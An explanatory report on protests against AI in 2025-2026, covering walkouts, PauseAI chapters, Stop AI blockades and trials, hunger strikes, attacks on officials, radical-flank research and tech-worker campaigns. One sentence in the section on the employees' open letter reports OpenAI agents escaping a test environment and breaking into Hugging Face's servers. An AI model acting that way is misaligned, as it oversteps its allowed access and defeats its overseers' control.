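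Neither Irreplaceable nor any news outlet appears to have published a national turnout figure. If the 50 sites averaged between 25 and 100 people, the total would be between 1,250 and 5,000. This is a guess based on three sites, and the total would be higher if reporters missed a few big rallies. By comparison, the Tea Party's first national rallies drew an average of roughly 800 to 1,500 people in each county that held one.

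Public radio, local television and newspapers covered the walkout on both coasts, and most of them reported the demand as well as the event. Some of the coverage came before the walkout and may have helped with recruitment. By early December, however, no politician or company appeared to have changed position because of the walkout.

### The Cal State contract

Protesters at San Diego State University had a more specific goal, which was to get the California State University system (Cal State) to cancel its three-year, $39 million contract with OpenAI (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). These students did have some economic leverage, because their university was the customer and an identifiable group of administrators could end the deal.

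The dispute began long before the walkout, in February 2025, when Cal State announced that it would give students, faculty and staff ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for educational institutions. It paid $17 million under a contract that no other company had bid for. *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that by March 2026 more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed a petition against renewing the contract. On 23 April students protested at Chico State as part of a day of action across the Cal State system (The Orion, *CSU-wide protest against OpenAI comes to Chico State*, 2026).

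Cal State renewed its deal anyway, agreeing by late May to pay $13 million a year for three more years, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). So by October the San Diego students were asking administrators to abandon a deal signed only months before, which is harder than persuading them not to sign.

The petition and the April protest both came before the renewal, so bad timing does not explain the defeat. The small number of objectors may be part of the reason. Cal State has about 460,000 students, so 1,600 signatures would be about 0.35% of them even if every signer was a student. Cancelling would also have meant giving up a flagship policy. Cal State's leaders wanted it to become the first AI-powered university system of its kind, and the chancellor, Mildred García, had boasted that no other system in the world was doing anything on this scale.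 The British government had much less to lose when it dropped its exam algorithm.

There is no sign that the October protest led Cal State to cancel its contract. The protests there evidently did not deter the separate University of California system, which in November made its own $1.2 million agreement with OpenAI to give all its students and faculty ChatGPT Edu. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that faculty members called the deal "unwise".

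### Marches in London and San Francisco

The London protests have grown, though from a low base. In June 2025, about 60 people joined a PauseAI protest at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Their specific complaint was that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without keeping earlier promises about assessing the model's risks. One of their slogans was that AI companies are less regulated than sandwich shops. A march that PauseAI helped to organise on 28 February 2026 drew more than 300 people by PauseAI's count, and as many as 500 by the highest estimates.

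Even the lower figure is five times the size of the 2025 protest. But two events are weak evidence of a trend, particularly when one was a demonstration against a single company and the other a march that several groups promoted. Organisers called further London rallies for 21 November and 5 December 2026. Without reliable attendance figures for those, it is impossible to say whether the growth has continued.

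Stop the AI Race has organised marches in San Francisco, where leading AI companies are within walking distance of each other. It was also a partner in the October walkout, and one of its organisers, Max Blair, spoke outside OpenAI that day. On Friday 18 September, ten days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, protesters marched to the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race. Eastman (2026), who writes for the conservative site Legal Insurrection, called them "a small but vocal contingent" in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. Eastman also mocked protests at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and in Poland.

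Sloan, the novelist drawn to a march by its clear objective, also wanted a pause. Sloan argues that even the keenest supporters of fast development agree that the technology is powerful, that nobody really understands how it works, and that its effects on the economy and on people's minds are profound and almost impossible to plan for. To Sloan, these facts call for great caution. Someone who thinks, like Marc Andreessen, that delay leads to deaths could accept all of them and still want to go faster, so the disagreement is about how much harm waiting would do.

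Some newer protests are about AI in schools. On 11 November about 50 people rallied outside Google's offices in New York (Pak, 2026, *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools*). They objected to AI in education generally, and to a new Google policy of disabling its search engine for schools that switch off its AI features. Groups in Chicago, Boulder, Durham and other cities held similar rallies the same day. The New York coalition wants a moratorium on AI in the city's schools. It had some reason for optimism, because in September the city had banned pupils up to eighth grade (about age 13) from using generative AI. The rally came too late to have caused that ban, but the ban shows that school authorities sometimes restrict AI without waiting for Congress.

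| Date in 2026 | Place | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London, march | More than 300 (highest estimates 500) | PauseAI, an organiser |
| 18 September | San Francisco, OpenAI and Anthropic | "Small", no number | Eastman, a critic |
| 20 October | San Francisco, OpenAI | About 24 | KQED |
| 20 October | Boston, State House | Dozens | Daily Hampshire Gazette |
| 20 October | SUNY Purchase | Dozens | News 12 |
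| 11 November | New York, Google | About 50 | Pak |

The turnout for the San Francisco walkout is the most surprising in the table. The city is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, and to many of the people most worried about their work, yet only about two dozen came. Some may have felt they had already had their say a month earlier. Holding it on a Tuesday, when most people have to work, and in Bayview, some way from the city centre, can't have helped either.

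### PauseAI's chapters

PauseAI tries to sustain campaigning after a march by organising volunteers into national and local chapters. The central organisation provides advice and materials, holds regular calls with chapter leaders and brings together representatives of the national groups. The chapters recruit people, hold protests and contact their own politicians.

In a post asking for funding, PauseAI argues that this work is worth doing because other groups already make clear arguments about the danger and experts have already drafted policies, but a civic movement is still needed to make politicians more likely to adopt them. PauseAI believes it is the only organisation building such a movement across continents, and that supporting it is among the best uses of money for anyone who wants to reduce the risk from AI. It has an interest in making these claims, since the post is meant to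 attract donations.

The Australian chapter is a good example of how the model works. One volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, then had an unsuccessful meeting with a staff member, who said that AI was not the politician's area and that no constituent had ever raised it. The chapter now gives new volunteers sample emails and compares which ones get replies. An experienced member can go with them to their first meeting, or go in their place. In Tasmania, a single letter led to an offer of a meeting. Another volunteer, a maths teacher with no political connections, says direct contact does change politicians' thinking, but "way too gradually".

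These are volunteers' own impressions, and one of them admits that the chapter is still working out how to measure its results. Getting a meeting shows access, but a politician can listen for years without doing anything. Australia also plays a minor role in developing frontier AI, as the maths teacher acknowledges. Still, the accounts suggest that a few dozen people can accomplish things by organising that they could not accomplish by holding placards.

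The most serious objection from readers of PauseAI's post was that somebody else could take over the movement. According to this argument, campaigners may think they are building support for an international treaty, but they are actually creating public anger that more skilful politicians or companies will decide how to use. The reader who passed on this objection gave the example of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to control the railways, but which the railways arguably came to use against competitors. AI companies might likewise set up a consortium to regulate themselves, win exemptions for their own "safety research", and shut out everyone else.

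PauseAI replied that it can guard against this with a precise demand that is hard to weaken, a non-partisan approach, and a structure that depends neither on one leader nor on a loose crowd. An Australian director described a small test of that structure. When a volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a representative from another country who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use them as fossil fuel companies have used "greenwashing". The example is encouraging, but spotting a bad idea among friends is much easier than keeping control of a bill in a legislature.

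Other readers pointed out that, to argue that campaigners should do nothing, critics would have to show not only that a movement could be taken over but that a captured movement would leave the world worse off than no movement at all. It might, for instance by giving the leading companies a legally protected monopoly. But almost any attempt to regulate AI carries the same risk, including one that experts negotiate in private.

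Another objection concerned recruits' motives. The maths teacher estimated that about half of the Australian chapter's recruits care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI. In response, the chapter keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction, and one reader thought the British group had been less disciplined. Irreplaceable faces the same trade-off. A group that welcomes every grievance will grow faster, but its leaders may then ask politicians for something that many members didn't join to get.

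Some critics also wanted PauseAI to say more about PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach. One objected to what they saw as personal attacks by the American group's leader on Twitter, while another read the same posts and liked much of them. PauseAI says that the two groups are distinct. That may be enough legally, but most people will not know it, so either group can damage the other's reputation.

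### Why so few of the worried people march

Polls show far more concern about AI than turnout at protests suggests. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. A poll for the Future of Life Institute later that year found that 64% thought companies should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it. The institute campaigns for that position, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but Pew also found widespread concern.

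Half of American adults is more than 130 million people. If the October walkout drew 5,000, the top of the rough range above, about one in 26,000 of those adults took part.

Part of the explanation is that polls measure what people think about AI when asked, but give little indication of how often they think about it. The survey by Battiston and colleagues showed that few people who say they would sign a petition on AI go on to do so. Marching takes much more effort than signing. A person can sincerely want strict rules for AI and still care more about rent, health care or immigration.

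The demand for a freeze probably shrinks the crowd further. Someone who is "more concerned than excited" may only want better labels on AI-generated pictures. Many people who would like some regulation don't want a freeze, and others use AI at work every day and would be reluctant to march against it.

Marching outside OpenAI's office may also feel pointless compared with opposing a data centre. People who object to a data centre can speak at a county hearing and watch the board vote, but there is no such hearing for a new frontier model.

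Organisers prefer another explanation, which is that hardly anyone has asked these people to do anything. This fits the Australian staff member's claim never to have heard from a constituent about AI, even though surveys there showed widespread concern. Organisers can test this explanation. If people stay away because nobody invited them, turnout should rise where a chapter has been active for a year or two, compared with similar places that have none. More invitations will make little difference if people stay away because AI matters less to them than other things.

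### "Small" and "manufactured"

Critics often claim both that the panic behind these protests is "manufactured", as Eastman's headline puts it, and that the crowds are small, as the article says. The criticism of crowd size is fair, since on the available figures every AI protest in the table would fit into a large school hall.

A protest's size is little guide to whether it is genuine, however. If rich donors were paying for crowds, the crowds they got were small. The better evidence for the charge is that professionals do much of the organising. Experienced activists founded Irreplaceable, which had a website, a petition and national partners within weeks of its launch. But protesters can have worries of their own even when organisers supply the date, slogan and T-shirts. The students at Purchase gave their own reasons for coming, which often differed from the official demand.

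Organisers answer the criticism that their movement is small by saying that movements start small. Irreplaceable reminds supporters that experts called the nuclear freeze naive before a million people marched for it, and its plan treats 2026 as a year for recruiting. But many more movements also started small and came to nothing, so a small start is no evidence that a movement will become large. Growth would be better evidence, and so far the only sign of it is the rise in London from 60 people to a few hundred.

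A stronger version of the argument does not depend on steady growth. Protest movements often expand suddenly after a shock, and the groups that already exist then have a big influence on what the new crowds demand. In July 2025 a writer who tracks AI protests put the chance of such a moment within two years at about one in three, with millions of people angry enough to join. The writer thought the most likely trigger was mass job losses, or perhaps a mishandled government surveillance scheme, rather than fear of extinction. If that happened, a few hundred trained volunteers could matter a great deal, but they would have to persuade crowds who had come mainly about their jobs that a pause was the answer.

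## Hunger strikes, blockades and violence

An AI company can easily ignore a few dozen protesters on the pavement. Some activists have tried to make up for their small numbers by going on hunger strike or blocking doors until the police came. Since April 2026, the conflict over AI has also turned violent, with shootings, a firebombing and many death threats. Nothing in the public record shows that a campaign group planned any of these crimes, but the crimes affect how the public sees all the campaigners.

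### Why protesters accept arrest

Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and peacefully, and accepting the punishment, to change a law or policy. Someone who risks jail is probably sincere. Civil disobedience also forces a response, because an owner can ignore people holding signs but has to negotiate with people blocking the door, wait for them to leave or call the police. Arrests attract reporters, and a trial lets the defendants argue their case in public.

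AI protesters lack an advantage that Black students had when they sat at whites-only lunch counters in the American South in 1960. The students were breaking the rule they wanted to abolish, so anyone who saw them arrested could see the injustice. People who block an AI company's entrance break trespass law, which they don't object to, and still have to explain the connection between their blockade and human extinction.

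### Stop AI's plan

Stop AI, the Oakland group that wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, has called on governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models at least as capable as GPT-4 and destroy the existing ones. Governments would start with any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the amount used for GPT-4. Stop AI would then lower the limit to 10¹², which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds. That would rule out most neural networks in use today, including many that read medical scans. The group accepts that a rapid change might cause infrastructure to collapse, but considers that better than extinction.

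Stop AI has two ideas about how to achieve its goal, and they don't fit together well. One is to recruit 3.5% of the population through protest and civil disobedience, though that threshold comes from campaigns to overthrow governments and may not apply to AI. The other is for a small group to repeatedly barricade AI offices and data centres, which Stop AI says could "very easily" stop the technology.

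For the second idea it cites Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and, according to Stop AI, won an end to new oil and gas licences with far less than 1% of the population. But the Labour Party had promised to end new licences before it won the 2024 election, and had other reasons to, including its climate targets. Just Stop Oil may have helped, but it did not physically stop the oil industry, which is what Stop AI hopes to do to AI companies.

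### The blockades and the trial

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain. The blockade's value lay in the attention it attracted. It can hardly have slowed OpenAI's work, since it took place on a Saturday and the company's models run in data centres far away.

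In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, Guido Reichstadter, who took part in the group's blockades, credited them with worldwide attention and with a subpoena calling Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. He also claimed a "right of necessity", the principle that a person may break a law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. Police had arrested him again for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

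Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher in her late sixties, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for the defence as an expert. The jury convicted her of all four misdemeanours, including trespass and unlawful assembly. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven, and fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

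Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026 insisting that she was "not the one that should be in jail" (Al Bawaba, *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026). Her punishment brought some publicity, but only about 20 people came to the press conference where Stop AI announced it. By then the group had moved its protests to San Francisco's City Hall because, Kaufmyn said, legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies. City supervisors are easier to meet than Altman, but they have little power over frontier AI.

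That same month, a larger group of more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. After two hours, police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The climate group Sunrise Movement organised the sit-in with QuitGPT, which campaigns against AI. The protesters' signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator". The sit-in was one of a series of actions in more than 20 states urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech". This demand was more achievable than a permanent ban, because a single politician can agree to it without waiting for Congress or China.

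### The hunger strikes of 2025

Reichstadter stopped eating at the end of August 2025 and spent about a month protesting outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, calling on the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. In early September Michaël Trazzi began a similar hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet soon joined. Trazzi stopped for medical reasons after about a week, and Sheremet stopped after a little over two weeks.

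The London strikers made a narrower demand. They wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would halt work on frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. A spokesperson replied that safety and responsible governance were priorities, but did not make the promise. Anthropic made no public concession either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace a year later, but there is no sign that the hunger strike influenced him.

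Hunger strikes have put the most pressure on prisons and governments, which are responsible for keeping the striker alive. Anthropic and DeepMind had no such duty to the strikers outside their offices. The strikers sensibly stopped before they came to lasting harm, but that meant the companies could wait for the strikes to end. The strikes brought a handful of people international press coverage, which a march of that size would not have done.

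### Attacks and threats

Soon after midnight on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre in his district. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson and his eight-year-old son woke to the gunfire but were unhurt. He did not change his position, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

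Four days later, a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reported that nobody was injured. State prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder, and federal prosecutors filed separate charges. According to court documents cited in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), he had written about AI and "our impending extinction".

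He pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that a preliminary hearing was due on 19 August. At that point no court had ruled on what he did or why. *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO* (Barr, 2026) reported that gunfire also struck Altman's house a few days after the firebombing, but no one can tell from the damage alone who fired or whether the shooting had anything to do with AI.

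Many more people have received threats. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to records that the Wall Street Journal saw. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes the effect on the industry. Local officials have less protection than executives. In May the treasurer of Saline Township in Michigan resigned over death threats connected with a huge data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, the Miami Herald reported.

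Officials get threats whichever way they vote. In August the city council of Marshall, Michigan, passed a one-year moratorium that opponents of data centres wanted. Ten days later police warned councillors of a credible death threat connected with a data centre project. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* reports that nobody knows which side the sender was on, so it would be wrong to attribute every threat to AI's opponents.

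Threats can harm peaceful campaigners even when nobody knows who made them. Some councils have cut back public comment at their meetings, where residents have most influence. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes police arresting residents at meetings about data centres. After the Indianapolis shooting, a new industry lobby group called the AI Infrastructure Coalition blamed opponents' "increasingly heated and false language", according to the energy news site Heatmap. Heatmap's reporter disputed the word "false". In September, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported that the company was building a system to monitor activism against AI. Companies have good reason to watch for people who threaten their staff, but a system that also tracked lawful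 critics could discourage legitimate protest.

In response, Stop AI points to a pledge it made before the attacks never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does. Critics worry that its beliefs could still lead to violence. If everyone is about to die, as the group says, a criminal record hardly matters, and someone desperate might decide that other people's safety hardly matters either. Stop AI replies that violence would not work. Many people who fear extinction also think violence is wrong in itself, which is a stronger reason because it doesn't depend on predicting whether violence would work.

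### Do radicals help moderates?

A movement's most extreme groups can change how people see its moderate ones. Researchers call this the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if people blame the moderates for what the radicals do.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for moderates in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied how radical the movement's other group was. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates then seemed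 less radical and easier to identify with. Radical aims did not have this effect. If that holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades would do more for PauseAI's reputation than Stop AI's plan to destroy GPT-4 would.

A study of real protests found something similar. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, a small gain of about 37 people in the sample. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news. The people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were also the ones who came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, as the theory predicts.

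Extreme protests that increase support for a moderate group may still reduce support for its cause. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read about protesters who blocked roads, damaged property or used milder methods. The more extreme the action, the less people supported the movement responsible, and in five of the six experiments they also became less favourable to its central cause. A blockade might therefore raise PauseAI's standing among AI groups but make a pause less popular.

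### Violence in the 1960s

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compares data on Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 with newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress, opinion polls and election results. In counties close to nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. Newspapers and politicians focused more on civil rights after these protests, especially when police or vigilantes had attacked peaceful marchers. When protesters started the violence, attention moved to crime and disorder.

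Wasow tested whether violence caused the change in votes by using rainfall, as the study of the Tea Party rallies did. Riots broke out in many cities after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but rain kept people indoors in some places. Wasow used that difference to estimate that violent protest moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans that November, probably enough to decide a close presidential election. The range is wide, and the estimate depends on the same assumption about rain as the Tea Party study.

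Violence does not always backfire. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that local voters became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. These voters knew the grievances behind the riot firsthand, whereas most white voters in 1968 saw the riots on the news.

Peaceful sacrifice and violence probably have different effects because of who gets hurt. When a hunger striker goes without food or police drag away someone who isn't resisting, the protester suffers, and onlookers may ask what could be worth it. When someone shoots at a councillor's house while a child is inside, people sympathise with the councillor, and the news is about catching the attacker. The radical tactics in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues included violence, but the results don't contradict this, because the experiments measured support for a moderate group that readers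 could clearly tell apart from the radicals.

### How far this applies to AI

The main difficulty in applying the research to AI is that most people probably can't name any group that campaigns on it. In the experiments, everyone had just read about two separate groups, and by late 2022 Just Stop Oil was notorious in Britain. Someone who hears that "AI protesters" chained a door has no moderate group in mind to compare them with, and may think worse of everyone who protests against AI. A casual reader could also easily confuse Stop AI, PauseAI and Stop the AI Race.

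Wasow's findings about peaceful protest may not apply well to AI campaigns, because they were strongest where the authorities were brutal, whereas San Francisco police offered Stop AI a place on the pavement a few feet away. The warning about violence seems more likely to apply, since it requires only that an attack makes the news. The Indianapolis shooting shows how quickly an industry group can use an attack against its opponents.

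Polls taken before and after the next big blockade could show which effect is stronger, if they asked separately about each group and about a pause. If support for a pause fell and PauseAI became no better known, the blockade would have harmed the cause without helping the moderates.

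## Protest by workers inside AI companies

Researchers and engineers inside AI companies can refuse to do the work, unlike protesters who block company entrances. Tech workers have protested against military uses of AI since 2018. In 2026, some of the industry's most senior researchers began to warn publicly about the speed of AI development.

### Why executives might listen

Frontier AI companies depend on a few highly specialised researchers, who are hard to replace and whom rivals would gladly hire. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of these researchers challenging executives at OpenAI and other companies. Any deal the companies strike with the government, or with each other, will also have to satisfy these researchers.

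Employees know things that outsiders can only guess at, such as what an unreleased model can do or which army is renting the company's computers. They can tell reporters, regulators or the public.

A company's reputation also affects whom it can hire. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many recruits chose the company for a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those employers almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. Amodei is praising his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible. By the same logic, a company known for punishing its critics should find hiring harder.

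### What weakens them

Most tech workers have much less bargaining power than a star researcher. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* that companies laid off close to 400,000 tech workers between the start of 2025 and June 2026. More than 600 people laid off by Oracle signed a joint letter asking for better severance pay. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, so they sent those too, without result.

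More than 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition in 2026 against a programme that records their mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, but kept the programme.

Employers can also fire the organisers. In 2019 more than 8,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter demanding action on climate change, and Amazon responded by pledging to reach net zero emissions by 2040. Two of the organisers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, gave their account to Tamara Kneese, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute. They say Amazon disciplined and threatened them after a climate strike, but fired them only when their group began organising with the company's low-paid workers. Kneese adds that tech workers change jobs so often that each new group of organisers knows little about what the previous one learned.

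Confidentiality rules discourage people from speaking even after they leave. New York magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on those interviews, notes that companies may let departing employees keep shares they have already earned only if they promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped such terms in 2024 after reporters exposed them.

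Even when employees get their company to drop a contract, the customer can hire a rival to do the same work.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Most employees learned of it in early 2018, from colleagues and then from the press. More than 4,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and to adopt a policy against ever building technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned.

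On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

Pi and colleagues credit employee protests with halting Google's military contract, and the evidence for that is good. The signatures and resignations came before the decision, no court or regulator had intervened, and Google had given no sign of wanting to end the contract. Yet fewer than 5% of Google's roughly 85,000 workers signed. The protest probably succeeded because the contract was small for Google and the company was competing hard for AI researchers, many of whom disliked military work.

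Other contractors, including the data company Palantir, carried on Project Maven after the employees' victory. In February 2025 Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance from its principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security. Executives could do this without asking employees because the protest had won only a company policy. In May 2026, eight years after the Maven protest, workers at Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise to fight the military use of the company's AI. They wanted power that management could not withdraw, which a union contract can provide.

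### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

Workers at Google and Amazon joined No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign against Project Nimbus. Under this contract, worth about $1.2 billion, the two companies have provided cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021. The workers feared that the Israeli military would use the technology against Palestinians, and the war in Gaza made the issue more urgent. Google said that Nimbus was for ordinary government work and was not aimed at weapons or intelligence. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026) argues that engineers share responsibility when armies use AI to select targets, as the Israeli military reportedly has.

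On 16 April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and more in the following week, about 50 in all by the campaign's count. The campaign said that some of the 50 had only been nearby, while Google said that everyone it fired had taken part in the disruption. Pichai told staff that the company was a business and not a place to "debate politics", and the contract continued.

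This protest failed where the Maven protest had succeeded partly because Nimbus was a much bigger contract, and leaving it would have offended a government and many customers. By 2024 Google had also laid off thousands of people, so its remaining staff had more to fear. Emily Mazo, who studies tech workers' organising at Columbia University, told Bansal that employees who protested over social issues before 2019 had mostly met with retaliation or silence, which suggests that Maven was the exception.

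The contract made a repeat of Maven harder. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that its terms forbade Google and Amazon to cut off the Israeli government's access, even if the government broke their usual conditions of use. Israeli officials had wanted this protection because they foresaw that employees or shareholders might press the companies to withdraw. Google's managers therefore could not have let the contract lapse in response to bad publicity, as they did with Maven.

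### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A group of Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid began campaigning in 2024 against the Israeli military's use of Azure, the company's cloud service. They interrupted executives' speeches, including one at Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary in April 2025, and the company fired several of them. In May Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

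On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Nine days later Microsoft ordered a new review. Later that month protesters camped at its headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired more of them. On 25 September Smith told staff that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The rest of its business with the Israeli military continued.

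The press investigation looks like the immediate cause. More than a year of protest had produced only a review that cleared the company, but the Guardian's article led to a new review before the camp or the office occupation. Smith said the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the article, and he thanked the newspaper for it.

But employees also helped make the investigation possible, because the reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside both the company and Israeli intelligence. The protests may also have made executives more afraid to ignore the report. Nobody can tell whether Microsoft would have acted on the same article if its employees had not protested, but the dates suggest that inside knowledge achieved more than disruptive protest.

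As with Maven, the customer could turn to another supplier. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 quickly moved its data off Microsoft's servers and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to Amazon's.

### The letter that the boss signed

The protests of 2018 to 2025 were mostly about who could use a company's technology. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies took up the issue of how fast AI was being developed. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

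The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that society might need more time, that no company or country would slow down alone while its competitors carried on, and that the means of slowing down together did not exist.

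The letter had 1,224 signatures a day after its release, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. Signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By an early count that took workforce sizes from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

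A letter signed by a company's chief executive is hardly a protest against him, but it puts pressure on governments and perhaps on companies whose leaders have not signed. The letter's mildness also helped it win support, since people could back it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the signatories had compromised too much to get such broad support. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement by promising better commutes.

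By late November the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and had recommended that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Both measures fit the letter's aims, but neither gives anyone a way to slow development, and there is no evidence that the letter caused them.

### Resignations and dismissals

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on making AI more capable, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on Twitter that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", and the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling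 with our lives* (2026).

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That makes it hard to argue that he was promoting the company for profit, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He had not uncovered any wrongdoing. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. His resignation is therefore evidence of a well-informed person's fears rather than of the company's conduct.

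The clearest response came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who agreed with Coxon the next day and promised the bill that he and Greg Casar introduced later that month. The bill was probably already in preparation, given how soon it followed, so Coxon may have drawn attention to it without prompting it.

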